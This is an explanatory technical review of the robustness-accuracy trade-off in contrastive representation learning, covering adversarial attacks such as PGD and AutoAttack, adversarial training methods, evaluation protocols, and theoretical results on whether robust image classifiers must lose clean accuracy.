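# The robustness-accuracy trade-off in contrastive representation learning

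## Contrastive encoders, perturbations and how the loss of accuracy is measured

Contrastive representation learning is a family of methods for training a neural network, called an encoder, on unlabelled data. The encoder turns an input, such as a photograph, into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the input's representation. During training, the encoder receives randomly altered copies of each photograph and learns to give similar vectors to copies of the same photograph and dissimilar vectors to copies of different photographs. A simple classifier trained on these vectors can then sort photographs into classes, often with far fewer labels than a network trained from scratch would need.

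Contrastive encoders, like most neural networks, are sensitive to changes in an image that are too small for a person to notice. An attacker can use such changes to alter the predicted class. Training can remove much of this sensitivity, but in many experiments the encoder then does worse on unaltered images. Researchers call this the robustness-accuracy trade-off. They do not yet know how much of the lost accuracy in contrastive encoders is unavoidable and how much comes from the training method.

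In a typical case, Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020, *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*) trained the same 18-layer network in two ways on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ordinary contrastive training, the resulting classifier got 91.25% of unaltered test images right (its clean accuracy), but only 0.63% when an attacker could shift every colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255 (its robust accuracy). With RoCL, their adversarial version of the training, clean accuracy was 83.71% and robust accuracy was 40.27%. Robust accuracy therefore rose by about 40 points, while clean accuracy fell by 7.5. The loss of clean accuracy is the clean accuracy of an ordinary encoder minus that of a robust encoder matched to it, and its size depends heavily on which two encoders are compared.

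### How a contrastive encoder learns

Most experiments on this trade-off build on SimCLR, a training method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR augments each image in a batch of $N$ twice, using a random crop resized to full size, colour distortion and blur, with new random settings each time. The two resulting views form a positive pair, and the other $2(N-1)$ views in the batch serve as negatives. The encoder $f$ maps each view to its representation, and a small network called the projection head maps the representation to a shorter vector $z$, which is used to compute the loss. After training, the projection head is discarded and the encoder is used without it.

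Crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, so without colour distortion a network could match views by their colour histograms and learn little about the objects in the photograph.

The loss for a positive pair $(i,j)$ is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, −1 for opposite ones), the sum runs over every view in the batch except $i$ itself, and $\tau$, the temperature, is a positive constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Chen and colleagues call this version NT-Xent; the more common name for the general form is InfoNCE.

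A batch of two images gives four views. If view $i$ has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 and −0.2 to the two negatives, then with $\tau = 0.5$ the three exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 0.67. The partner's share of their sum is 0.76, so the loss is $-\log 0.76 \approx 0.27$. At a temperature of 0.1, the same similarities would give a loss below 0.001, because the partner's exponential would make up almost all of the sum. Real batches are far larger, and in a batch of 8,192 images each positive pair is compared with 16,382 negatives.

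Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced the name InfoNCE in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Among $N$ candidates, one belongs with a given context $c$ and the rest are random draws. The loss is the cross-entropy of picking the right one. They showed that the best possible score for a candidate $x$ is proportional to $p(x|c)/p(x)$, which is how much likelier the context makes it, and that $\log N$ minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between candidate and context, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

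Many later authors used the loss to estimate that information, although the bound can never exceed $\log N$, however much information there is. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator. They found that a small modification made the loss estimate information accurately but did not improve the encoders on later tasks. A low InfoNCE loss is therefore poor evidence of how much information an encoder has kept.

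### Attacks, and training against them

An experiment on robustness must first specify what the attacker may do. The usual limit is a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the most that any colour value may change. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, a value of 100 on the 0–255 scale can become anything from 92 to 108. Robust accuracy can only be interpreted alongside $\epsilon$. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, doubling $\epsilon$ to 16/255 reduced the robust encoder's accuracy under attack from 40.27% to 9.55%.

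To find a damaging change within the budget, most researchers use projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker computes, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the classifier's loss, moves each pixel a small step $\alpha$ that way, pulls back any pixel that has left the permitted range, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\epsilon)}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

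Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights, $y$ the correct label, and $\Pi$ the step that projects the perturbed image back into the permitted set $B(x,\epsilon)$ around the original image $x$.

A classifier that withstands PGD may still fail against a stronger attack, so accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and sometimes a very loose one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this partly to PGD's fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant can therefore make PGD fail without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

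Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs a fixed set of four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, a third gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which queries the classifier without using gradients. They tested it on more than 50 published defences, and in all but two cases it gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

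Kim and colleagues tested RoCL with PGD, and raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 lowered its robust accuracy by only half a point. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because PGD may still miss adversarial examples that a different attack would find, even with more steps. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) reports robust accuracy of 40.44% under PGD and 37.62% under AutoAttack for a different contrastive encoder. This gap of about three points is as large as many of the improvements that papers in this field report.

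The standard defence is to train on attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximization, an attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that increases the loss most. The trainer then chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation, which is the outer minimization. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch and updates the weights using the perturbed images as training data.

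PGD is not guaranteed to find the true inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better, but granted that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

The formula needs a label $y$, which contrastive training does not have. Adversarial contrastive training replaces $L$ with the InfoNCE loss, so the attacker tries to make a view of one image look to the encoder like a view of another. In the example above, if a small perturbation of view $i$ cuts the similarity to its partner from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises the similarity to the first negative from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss rises from 0.27 to 1.05. The next weight update then adjusts the encoder to reduce the loss on the perturbed view.

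### Two kinds of invariance

Ordinary contrastive training makes an encoder insensitive to colour shifts and even to crops that remove most of a picture. It does not make the encoder insensitive to a change of 8 steps in 255, as the 0.63% in the opening case shows. The literature calls both properties invariance, but they differ in two respects.

One is the difference between an average and a worst case. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are random augmentations, the part of the contrastive loss that pulls views together amounts to keeping

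$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{A_1,A_2}\,\|f(A_1(x)) - f(A_2(x))\|^2$$

small, where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. An attacker cares about the largest change available, which for small perturbations is

$$\mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|^2 .$$

Suppose an encoder outputs vectors of length 1 and gives both views in a pair the same representation, except in one pair in 10,000, where it sends the two views to opposite points. The squared distance for that pair is 4, so the maximum over all pairs is 4, but the average is only 0.0004 and would hardly affect training.

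Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *ArCL*, prove a version of this for a toy problem. Each data point has two independent, normally distributed coordinates. The label depends only on whether the first is positive, and the augmentation multiplies the second by random noise. They show that for any positive bound on the average misalignment, however small, some representation meets the bound but classifies much better under one fixed multiplier than under another. The proposition doesn't show that training finds such representations.

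The average distance between views of an image limits the maximum distance more tightly when the distance varies smoothly across views. *Towards the Generalization of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) uses the average distance to bound the share of images that have two distant views. The bound requires, among other assumptions, that the augmented image changes at a limited rate as the strength of a colour distortion or blur increases. Without some such condition, the average can be small even when a rare view is far from the others.

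The set of alterations matters too. The ArCL method of Zhao and colleagues replaces the average distance between views of an image with the distance between the two farthest views. This is a worst case over crops and colour changes, which they class as robustness to shifts in the data distribution, separate from adversarial robustness. Conversely, adding random noise within the 8/255 budget would test small perturbations, but only on average. An experiment in which stronger cropping improves clean accuracy is therefore evidence about average invariance to augmentations, not evidence that a model can gain adversarial robustness without losing accuracy.

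### Turning an encoder into a classifier

Researchers can measure an encoder's clean accuracy only after building a classifier on it, which they do in several ways.

The simplest evaluation is the linear probe on clean inputs, which Chen and colleagues used for SimCLR. Researchers freeze the encoder and train a single linear layer on its representations of ordinary labelled images. Any robustness the classifier shows must come largely from the encoder, because the linear layer was trained without adversarial examples.

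Kim and colleagues also trained the linear layer on attacked images, with the encoder still frozen. For RoCL, this raised robust accuracy from 40.27% to 47.69% and lowered clean accuracy from 83.71% to 80.43%. Since the encoder was the same in both cases, the 3.3-point drop in clean accuracy came from the change in how the linear layer was trained.

Adversarial full fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained encoder and updates all its weights through adversarial training with labels. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) argue in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* that this makes robust pre-training matter less, since fine-tuning repeats much of what pre-training did. They prefer the clean linear probe. They leave out full fine-tuning on clean images because, they say, it cannot preserve the robustness gained in pre-training.

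Luo and colleagues tested the same encoders on CIFAR-10 under all three protocols, using AutoAttack at 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in per cent, for three adversarial contrastive methods, RoCL, AdvCL and ACL. AdvCL, from Fan and colleagues, normally uses outside data but does not here. ACL comes from *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020).

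| Encoder | Linear probe, clean inputs | Linear probe, attacked inputs | Adversarial full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 77.90 / 26.12 | 75.62 / 29.69 | 78.51 / 45.02 |
| ACL | 79.32 / 37.62 | 76.57 / 40.91 | 82.11 / 49.46 |
| AdvCL | 73.23 / 37.46 | 73.15 / 37.28 | 82.31 / 48.58 |

AdvCL trails ACL by six points in clean accuracy under the clean probe but is slightly ahead after full fine-tuning, so their ranking depends on the evaluation method. Full fine-tuning also reduces the spread in robust accuracy from 11.5 points to 4.4, much as Fan and colleagues would predict.

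Jiang and colleagues also applied adversarial full fine-tuning to an ordinary SimCLR encoder, which had been pre-trained without attacks. The resulting classifier reached 81.57% clean accuracy and 49.97% robust accuracy, compared with 82.19% and 52.82% when fine-tuning started from the ACL encoder. Robust pre-training therefore raised clean accuracy by about 0.6 points here. But both classifiers were fine-tuned adversarially, so the comparison shows which encoder is the better starting point but doesn't measure how much clean accuracy a classifier loses by becoming robust.

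Encoders trained on images and their captions, such as CLIP, can classify images zero-shot, meaning without labelled training images for the task. The classifier encodes a short description of each class and assigns an image to the class whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector. Because there is no probe to train, a change in zero-shot accuracy comes from the encoders, provided the descriptions stay the same.

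### What the cost is a cost against

The measured accuracy of the ACL encoder depends heavily on the test set-up. Its batch-normalisation layers rescale internal signals using their typical mean and spread. Clean and attacked images produce different statistics, so Jiang and colleagues kept a separate set of these settings for each and shared all the other weights. With the clean settings and a linear probe trained on clean images, the encoder reached 91.02% clean accuracy and 0.20% robust accuracy. Switching to the adversarial settings changed these to 79.76% and 30.31%, and also training the probe on attacked inputs changed them to 74.22% and 44.22%. Compared with the 91.25% of the SimCLR encoder in the opening case, the ACL encoder therefore loses 0.2, 11.5 or 17 points of clean accuracy, and the smallest loss comes with almost no robustness.

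The choice of baseline can determine whether adversarial contrastive training appears to lower or raise clean accuracy. RoCL's clean accuracy of 83.71% is 7.5 points below SimCLR's and 9.1 points below that of an ordinary network that Kim and colleagues trained with labels (92.82%), but 2.1 points above that of a network trained adversarially with labels (81.63%). Each comparison is useful for some purpose, but only the one with SimCLR comes close to isolating the effect of the adversarial part of contrastive training, because the other two baselines also differ from RoCL in using labels.

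Comparisons across papers are even less reliable. When Luo and colleagues evaluated RoCL with the same architecture, dataset and kind of probe as Kim and colleagues, they got 77.90% clean accuracy instead of the 83.71% originally reported. That 5.8-point difference equals most of the accuracy lost in the opening case. The two figures for ACL were much closer, at 79.32% against the original 79.76%. Outside data can change the results as much. AdvCL normally takes its pseudo-labels from a model trained on ImageNet, a far larger image collection, which raises its clean accuracy under the clean probe from 73.23% to 80.85%.

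A fair estimate of the clean accuracy lost to robust training requires an ordinary and a robust encoder trained on the same images, with the same architecture, augmentations and length of training, and evaluated with the same protocol. The augmentations must match because they affect clean accuracy on their own. When Kim and colleagues applied their contrastive augmentations to TRADES, a well-known method of adversarial training with labels, its clean accuracy fell from 77.03% to 73.26% with no change in the attack. Robust accuracy must be reported alongside clean accuracy, under a stated perturbation budget and preferably under AutoAttack, because an encoder can always keep more clean accuracy by being less robust. If the difference in clean accuracy is only two or three points, a single training run of each encoder is not enough to establish it.

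## Mathematical arguments from classification: must robustness cost accuracy?

A careful comparison of two encoders measures the loss in clean accuracy, but doesn't show whether a better training method could have avoided it. Most mathematical work on this question concerns classifiers trained with labels. For some kinds of data, theorists have proved that robust classifiers must be less accurate even with unlimited training examples. Other results attribute the loss to a shortage of data, which more examples or better training could overcome. These results start from different assumptions and don't contradict each other, so which ones apply to real images depends on which assumptions those images meet.

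### Data on which robust classifiers must lose accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple two-class task. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The $d$ weak features are independent normal variables, each with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

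With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign gives about 99.9% clean accuracy. An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift each weak feature towards the wrong class, which moves the mean of the average to $-0.03y$ and reduces accuracy to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attacker, because a shift of 0.06 cannot change the sign of a feature equal to 1 or −1.

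No cleverer combination of the features avoids the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier has clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy against a budget of $2\eta$ or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p = 0.95$, the bound is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

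The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose strong feature indicates one class while their weak features indicate the other. Without an attacker, such inputs occur when the strong feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. An attacker can produce inputs with the same distribution by shifting the weak features of examples whose strong feature is right, which are 95% of all examples. No classifier can tell the two cases apart, so relying on the weak features improves accuracy on the 5% but lets the attacker cause errors on the 95%.

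More data would not help here, because the classifier with the lowest possible clean error is vulnerable. But its vulnerability depends heavily on the attacker's budget. Against an attacker limited to 0.01, averaging the weak features still gives 97.7% robust accuracy, and it beats the strong feature on both clean and robust accuracy.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an even starker example in one dimension. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the switches makes no errors on clean inputs, but every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a switch, so an attacker who can move inputs by up to $\epsilon$ always succeeds. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, and the attacker cannot make it worse. The example is extreme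 because the attacker can move an input to where the correct label is different, while the usual definition of robust accuracy still counts the original label as correct.

Robustness can also reduce accuracy on much more ordinary data, as *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) illustrates. The paper studies transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention, which receive labelled examples of a new task as part of their input and classify a further input without any change to their weights. In every task the two classes are normal distributions with opposite means. The data are rotated at random for each task, but the mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ are otherwise the same throughout. The attacker perturbs only the input to be classified, by a Euclidean distance of at most $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$,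 where $d$ is the number of input dimensions.

Kumano's theorem on clean accuracy requires the following:

- $\mu$ is not zero, and $\Sigma$ is symmetric and positive definite.
- The attacker's distance $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ is smaller than the length of $\mu$.
- The network has at least $r$ layers, where $r$ is the number of distinct eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ in whose eigenspaces $\mu$ has a nonzero component.
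- The loss is twice differentiable, with a negative first derivative and a positive second derivative everywhere, and both derivatives are bounded.
- The numbers of training tasks and of examples per task are infinite, and the trained weights minimise the adversarial loss within a sufficiently large bound on their size.

Under these conditions, the clean error of the adversarially trained network exceeds the lowest achievable error by a fixed positive amount if $\epsilon > 0$ and $r \ge 2$. The two errors are equal if $\epsilon = 0$ or $r = 1$.

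The reason lies in the weights of the best linear classifier. Without an attacker they are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, and with one to $(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$, where $\tau$ grows with the attacker's budget. Suppose there are two independent coordinates, both with mean 1 but with variances of 4 and 0.25. The best weights without an attacker are 0.25 and 4, which give 98.0% clean accuracy. An attacker who can move the input by 0.82 exploits the large weight and reduces accuracy to 67.7%. The best weights against this attacker are 0.2 and 0.8 ($\tau = 1$), which raise robust accuracy to 71.4% but lower clean accuracy to 96.1%. If the variances were equal (the case $r = 1$), $\tau$ would shrink both weights by the same factor, so the classifier's decisions and its clean accuracy would stay the same.

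In all three constructions, some inputs are ambiguous or lie close to the other class. Experiments are needed to determine whether this is also true of photographs of cats and dogs.

### The TRADES loss

Zhang and colleagues also gave a general way of accounting for errors under attack. An attacker succeeds on an input either because the classifier gets it wrong already or because the classifier gets it right but the decision boundary lies within the budget. Hence

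$$R_{\mathrm{rob}} = R_{\mathrm{nat}} + R_{\mathrm{bdy}},$$

where $R_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is the error rate under attack, $R_{\mathrm{nat}}$ the error rate on clean inputs, and $R_{\mathrm{bdy}}$ the share of inputs that are correct but too close to the boundary. In the example of switching labels, the accurate classifier has a natural error of 0 and a boundary error of 1. The constant classifier has 1/2 and 0.

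This equation holds for every classifier and does not imply a trade-off, since both terms on the right can be zero. Its practical value is that a trainer can penalise the two terms separately. Neither error rate is differentiable, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with smooth losses. The result is TRADES:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L(f(X),Y) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|X'-X\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f(X),f(X'))\Big]$$

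The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for the clean image and its worst perturbation. Unlike the loss in standard adversarial training, this second term does not depend on the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the balance. Zhang and colleagues varied it for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a 20-step PGD attack:

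| Weight on the robustness term ($1/\lambda$) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6. The clean accuracy lost for each point of robust accuracy gained therefore depends on how robust the classifier already is, which a single pair of accuracies cannot show. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same range of weights changed clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

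The pattern confirms that the weight works as intended. Zhang and colleagues also regard it as confirming their theory, but the figures come from one loss, one network and one dataset, and they don't rule out a classifier that does better on both measures.

### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that a classifier can be both robust and accurate on standard image datasets. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class, defined as the largest difference in any pixel value on a scale of 0 to 1. If the closest pair is more than twice the attacker's budget apart, the attacker cannot move two images of different classes to the same point.

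| Dataset | Usual budget $\epsilon$ | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair between test and training sets | Closest training pair divided by $2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The figures exclude a handful of duplicated images with conflicting labels and very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 in SVHN.

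If inputs of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can make no errors on either unperturbed inputs or inputs perturbed by less than $r$. One such classifier gives each class $i$ the score $\mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)})/r$, where $\mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)})$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest possible member of the class, and chooses the class with the lowest score. An unperturbed input has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. A perturbation smaller than $r$ changes each score by less than 1, so the correct class still has the lowest score.

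This works because the scores change slowly near the data. Yang and colleagues call a function $L$-locally Lipschitz at radius $r$ if moving any distance up to $r$ changes no output by more than $L$ times that distance. The scores above satisfy this with $L = 1/r$. They need not be smooth elsewhere, and the class with the lowest score can still change abruptly in the empty space between classes.

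The classifier in the proof must know exactly which images each class can contain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only the images in the datasets and so do not establish perfect accuracy on new ones. They still expect high accuracy and robustness to be possible on these test sets, because pairs of close images from different classes are too rare to appear in them.

This inference is weaker than it looks, because a sample in many dimensions can be well separated even when the underlying classes overlap. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with the values used above, two inputs from opposite classes differ in 10,000 weak features, and each difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4. In a dataset of any realistic size, the largest difference would almost certainly exceed 1 for every such pair, well above the separation threshold of 0.12, which is twice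 the attacker's budget. The classifier constructed in the proof would therefore classify the sample perfectly under attack, even though no classifier is both very accurate and very robust on new inputs from the same source.

Yang and colleagues reply to Tsipras and colleagues that the classes in this task are not truly separated. They add that its bound applies only to budgets of at least $2\eta$, whereas typical budgets are much smaller than the separation they measured. But that separation is a distance between whole images, while $\eta$ is the average shift of one weak feature, so the separation can be large even when $\eta$ is small.

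In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out that the perturbations in these experiments are meant to be imperceptible, so people are already accurate and robust classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that people are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. Human vision therefore makes it plausible that a modern classifier could be robust and keep most of its accuracy, but not that it could keep the last few percentage points.

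### Costs that come from limited data

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, training may not find it. Raghunathan and colleagues showed how this can happen in an almost ideal setting, where the true function is linear, the labels contain no noise, and every perturbed example keeps its correct label. They compared a linear predictor that fits the original training examples with one that also fits perturbed copies. When many predictors fit equally well, the training procedure picks the one with the smallest weights.

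In one instance of their three-weight example, the true weights are 1, 0 and some third value, and the only training input is $(0,0,1)$. This input determines the third weight but doesn't constrain the other two, so the procedure sets them to 0. Adding the input $(1,1,0)$ with its correct label, 1, forces the first two weights to sum to 1, and the smallest pair that does so is 0.5 and 0.5. The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the second weight, which was correct, is now wrong by 0.5.

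Whether this helps depends on which inputs are common. If the second coordinate has an average square of 10 and the first an average square of 1, with no correlation between them, the expected squared error rises from 1 to $0.25 + 10 \times 0.25 = 2.75$. A correct example has made the predictor worse. Raghunathan and colleagues derived the general condition:

$$L_{\mathrm{std}}(\hat\theta_{\mathrm{std}}) - L_{\mathrm{std}}(\hat\theta_{\mathrm{aug}}) = v^\top\Sigma v + 2w^\top\Sigma v$$

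The left side is the clean error of the ordinary predictor minus that of the predictor that also fits perturbed examples. $\Sigma$ is the matrix of average products between input coordinates, $v$ is the part of the true weights that the extra examples newly determine, and $w$ is the part that remains undetermined. The term $v^\top\Sigma v$ is the benefit of the extra information. The other term can be negative, and in the example it is −4.5, which outweighs the benefit of 2.75. If the training examples and their perturbed copies together determine all the weights, $w$ is zero and the extra examples cannot increase the clean error. The same holds if $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, because a preference for small weights is then the right one.

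This kind of accuracy loss disappears with enough data, and the data need not have labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary predictor labels a large set of unlabelled inputs, and the robust predictor then learns to match those labels and resist perturbations. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for noiseless linear regression, this gives the lowest possible robust error without raising the clean error above that of the ordinary predictor. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports a similar result for a curve-fitting problem in which the true function is a staircase. With few examples, the robust predictor generalises worse than the ordinary one. The gap narrows as examples are added, and robust self-training removes most of the gap.

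Raghunathan and colleagues found that, for neural networks on CIFAR-10, robust self-training with extra unlabelled images gave lower clean and robust error than ordinary adversarial training at every training-set size they tried. This shows only that unlabelled data recover some of the lost accuracy.

The evidence on labelled data is less consistent. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 narrows as the training set grows, which they take as a sign that it might vanish with infinite data. Tsipras and colleagues instead found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples, most clearly on MNIST, but did worse than ordinary training when there were more. The gap may first widen and then narrow, but neither set of experiments shows what would happen with far more data than the standard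 datasets contain.

Measurements by Yang and colleagues give more direct evidence that generalisation is a large part of the problem. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images, and about 93% when a 10-step PGD attack perturbed them. On test images the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. The network is therefore both accurate and robust on its training images, but much less so on new ones. Its clean accuracy fell by 16 points between training and test images, compared with about 6 for the ordinary network.

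Local smoothness alone did not predict success. Yang and colleagues measured the largest change in a network's output relative to the change in its input, averaged over test images. Adversarial training reduced this average from 426 to 26. A method that penalises large gradients reached almost the same smoothness, 29, but had only 21.32% robust accuracy and 80.74% clean accuracy. A useful classifier must also keep its scores for different classes far enough apart, as the proof requires.

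They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to improve generalisation. On SVHN, adding dropout to both the robust and the ordinary network narrowed the gap in clean accuracy from 3.5 points to 1.5 for one robust method. The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the most robust network, trained with TRADES and dropout, reached 84.69% clean accuracy, still 9 points below the ordinary network with dropout.

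Supervised adversarial training has still not closed this gap. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) still describe the trade-off as an open problem, and their experiments suggest that part of it is an avoidable result of standard training. They singled out CIFAR-10 training images for which the usual perturbation budget seems poorly suited. The network classifies these images correctly, but a perturbation of less than 0.8/255 can change the prediction.

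Weakening or removing the training perturbations for these images hardly changed the network's robustness, and reducing them by a suitable amount improved clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations for all the other images made the network much less robust.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between differences in the input and differences in the network's internal representation. The experiment does not test that explanation directly, but it shows that applying the full budget to every image can reduce accuracy unnecessarily. They also analyse two normally distributed classes in $d$ dimensions, with means of length $\sqrt{d}$ and a standard deviation of at most $d^{1/4}/32$. In this model, on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ unlabelled examples are enough to close the gap between the lower bounds on clean and robust error. Their training method improves on earlier robust methods,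 which is easier than matching the clean accuracy of ordinary training.

Kumano's experiments on real images, using six-layer models with standard attention, also show a trade-off. On two-class tasks from Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4% and clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. The drop in clean accuracy on Caltech-256 is within the variation between training runs.

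### When invariance reaches across classes

The arguments so far assume that the attacker's perturbations leave the true label unchanged. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines perturbations that change it. In an invariance adversarial example, the true label changes but the classifier's answer does not, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. If the perturbation budget is larger than the distance from an image to the nearest image of another class, a classifier that is robust over the whole budget must make this kind of error.

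They tested this on MNIST by altering 100 test digits so that people would read them as different digits. An automated search found the closest training digit of another class, after small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it within the perturbation budget. With a budget of 0.4 on the 0–1 scale, people changed their answer for 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of those altered by hand. One classifier came with a mathematical guarantee that it would still give the original label for 87% of digits under any perturbation of this size. The guarantee was valid, but the classifier agreed with people on only 60% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the hand-altered ones.

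People changed their answer for 21% of the automatically altered digits and 26% of the hand-altered ones, even at a budget of 0.3. Yang and colleagues found that the closest two MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, so a budget of 0.3 would seem safe. The distance between images in a dataset can therefore overstate the distance between the classes as people see them.

These errors do not lower clean accuracy as researchers usually measure it, because the altered digits are not in the test set. The budgets are also large. A budget of 0.4, or 102/255, is almost 13 times the usual one for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same problem in more complex images once classifiers can withstand larger perturbations. Choosing a better measure of distance is not an easy solution, since they prove that constructing one that always places images of the same class closer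 together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task.

For encoders, overlap has a simple consequence that does affect clean accuracy. Suppose an encoder $f$ gives exactly the same representation to a data point and to every input within $\epsilon$ of it. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two data points at most $2\epsilon$ apart. Their midpoint $m$ is within $\epsilon$ of both, so

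$$f(x) = f(m) = f(x').$$

Any classifier built on the encoder must give $x$ and $x'$ the same label. If their true labels differ, it gets at least one of them wrong, no matter how complex it is or how many labelled examples it is trained on. If 10% of test images formed separate pairs like this, clean accuracy could not exceed 95%. The same constraint applies to longer chains: if each data point is within $2\epsilon$ of the next, the whole chain has one representation. In Zhang and colleagues' example of switching labels, the chain covers every input, so no classifier on top of the encoder can do better than chance.

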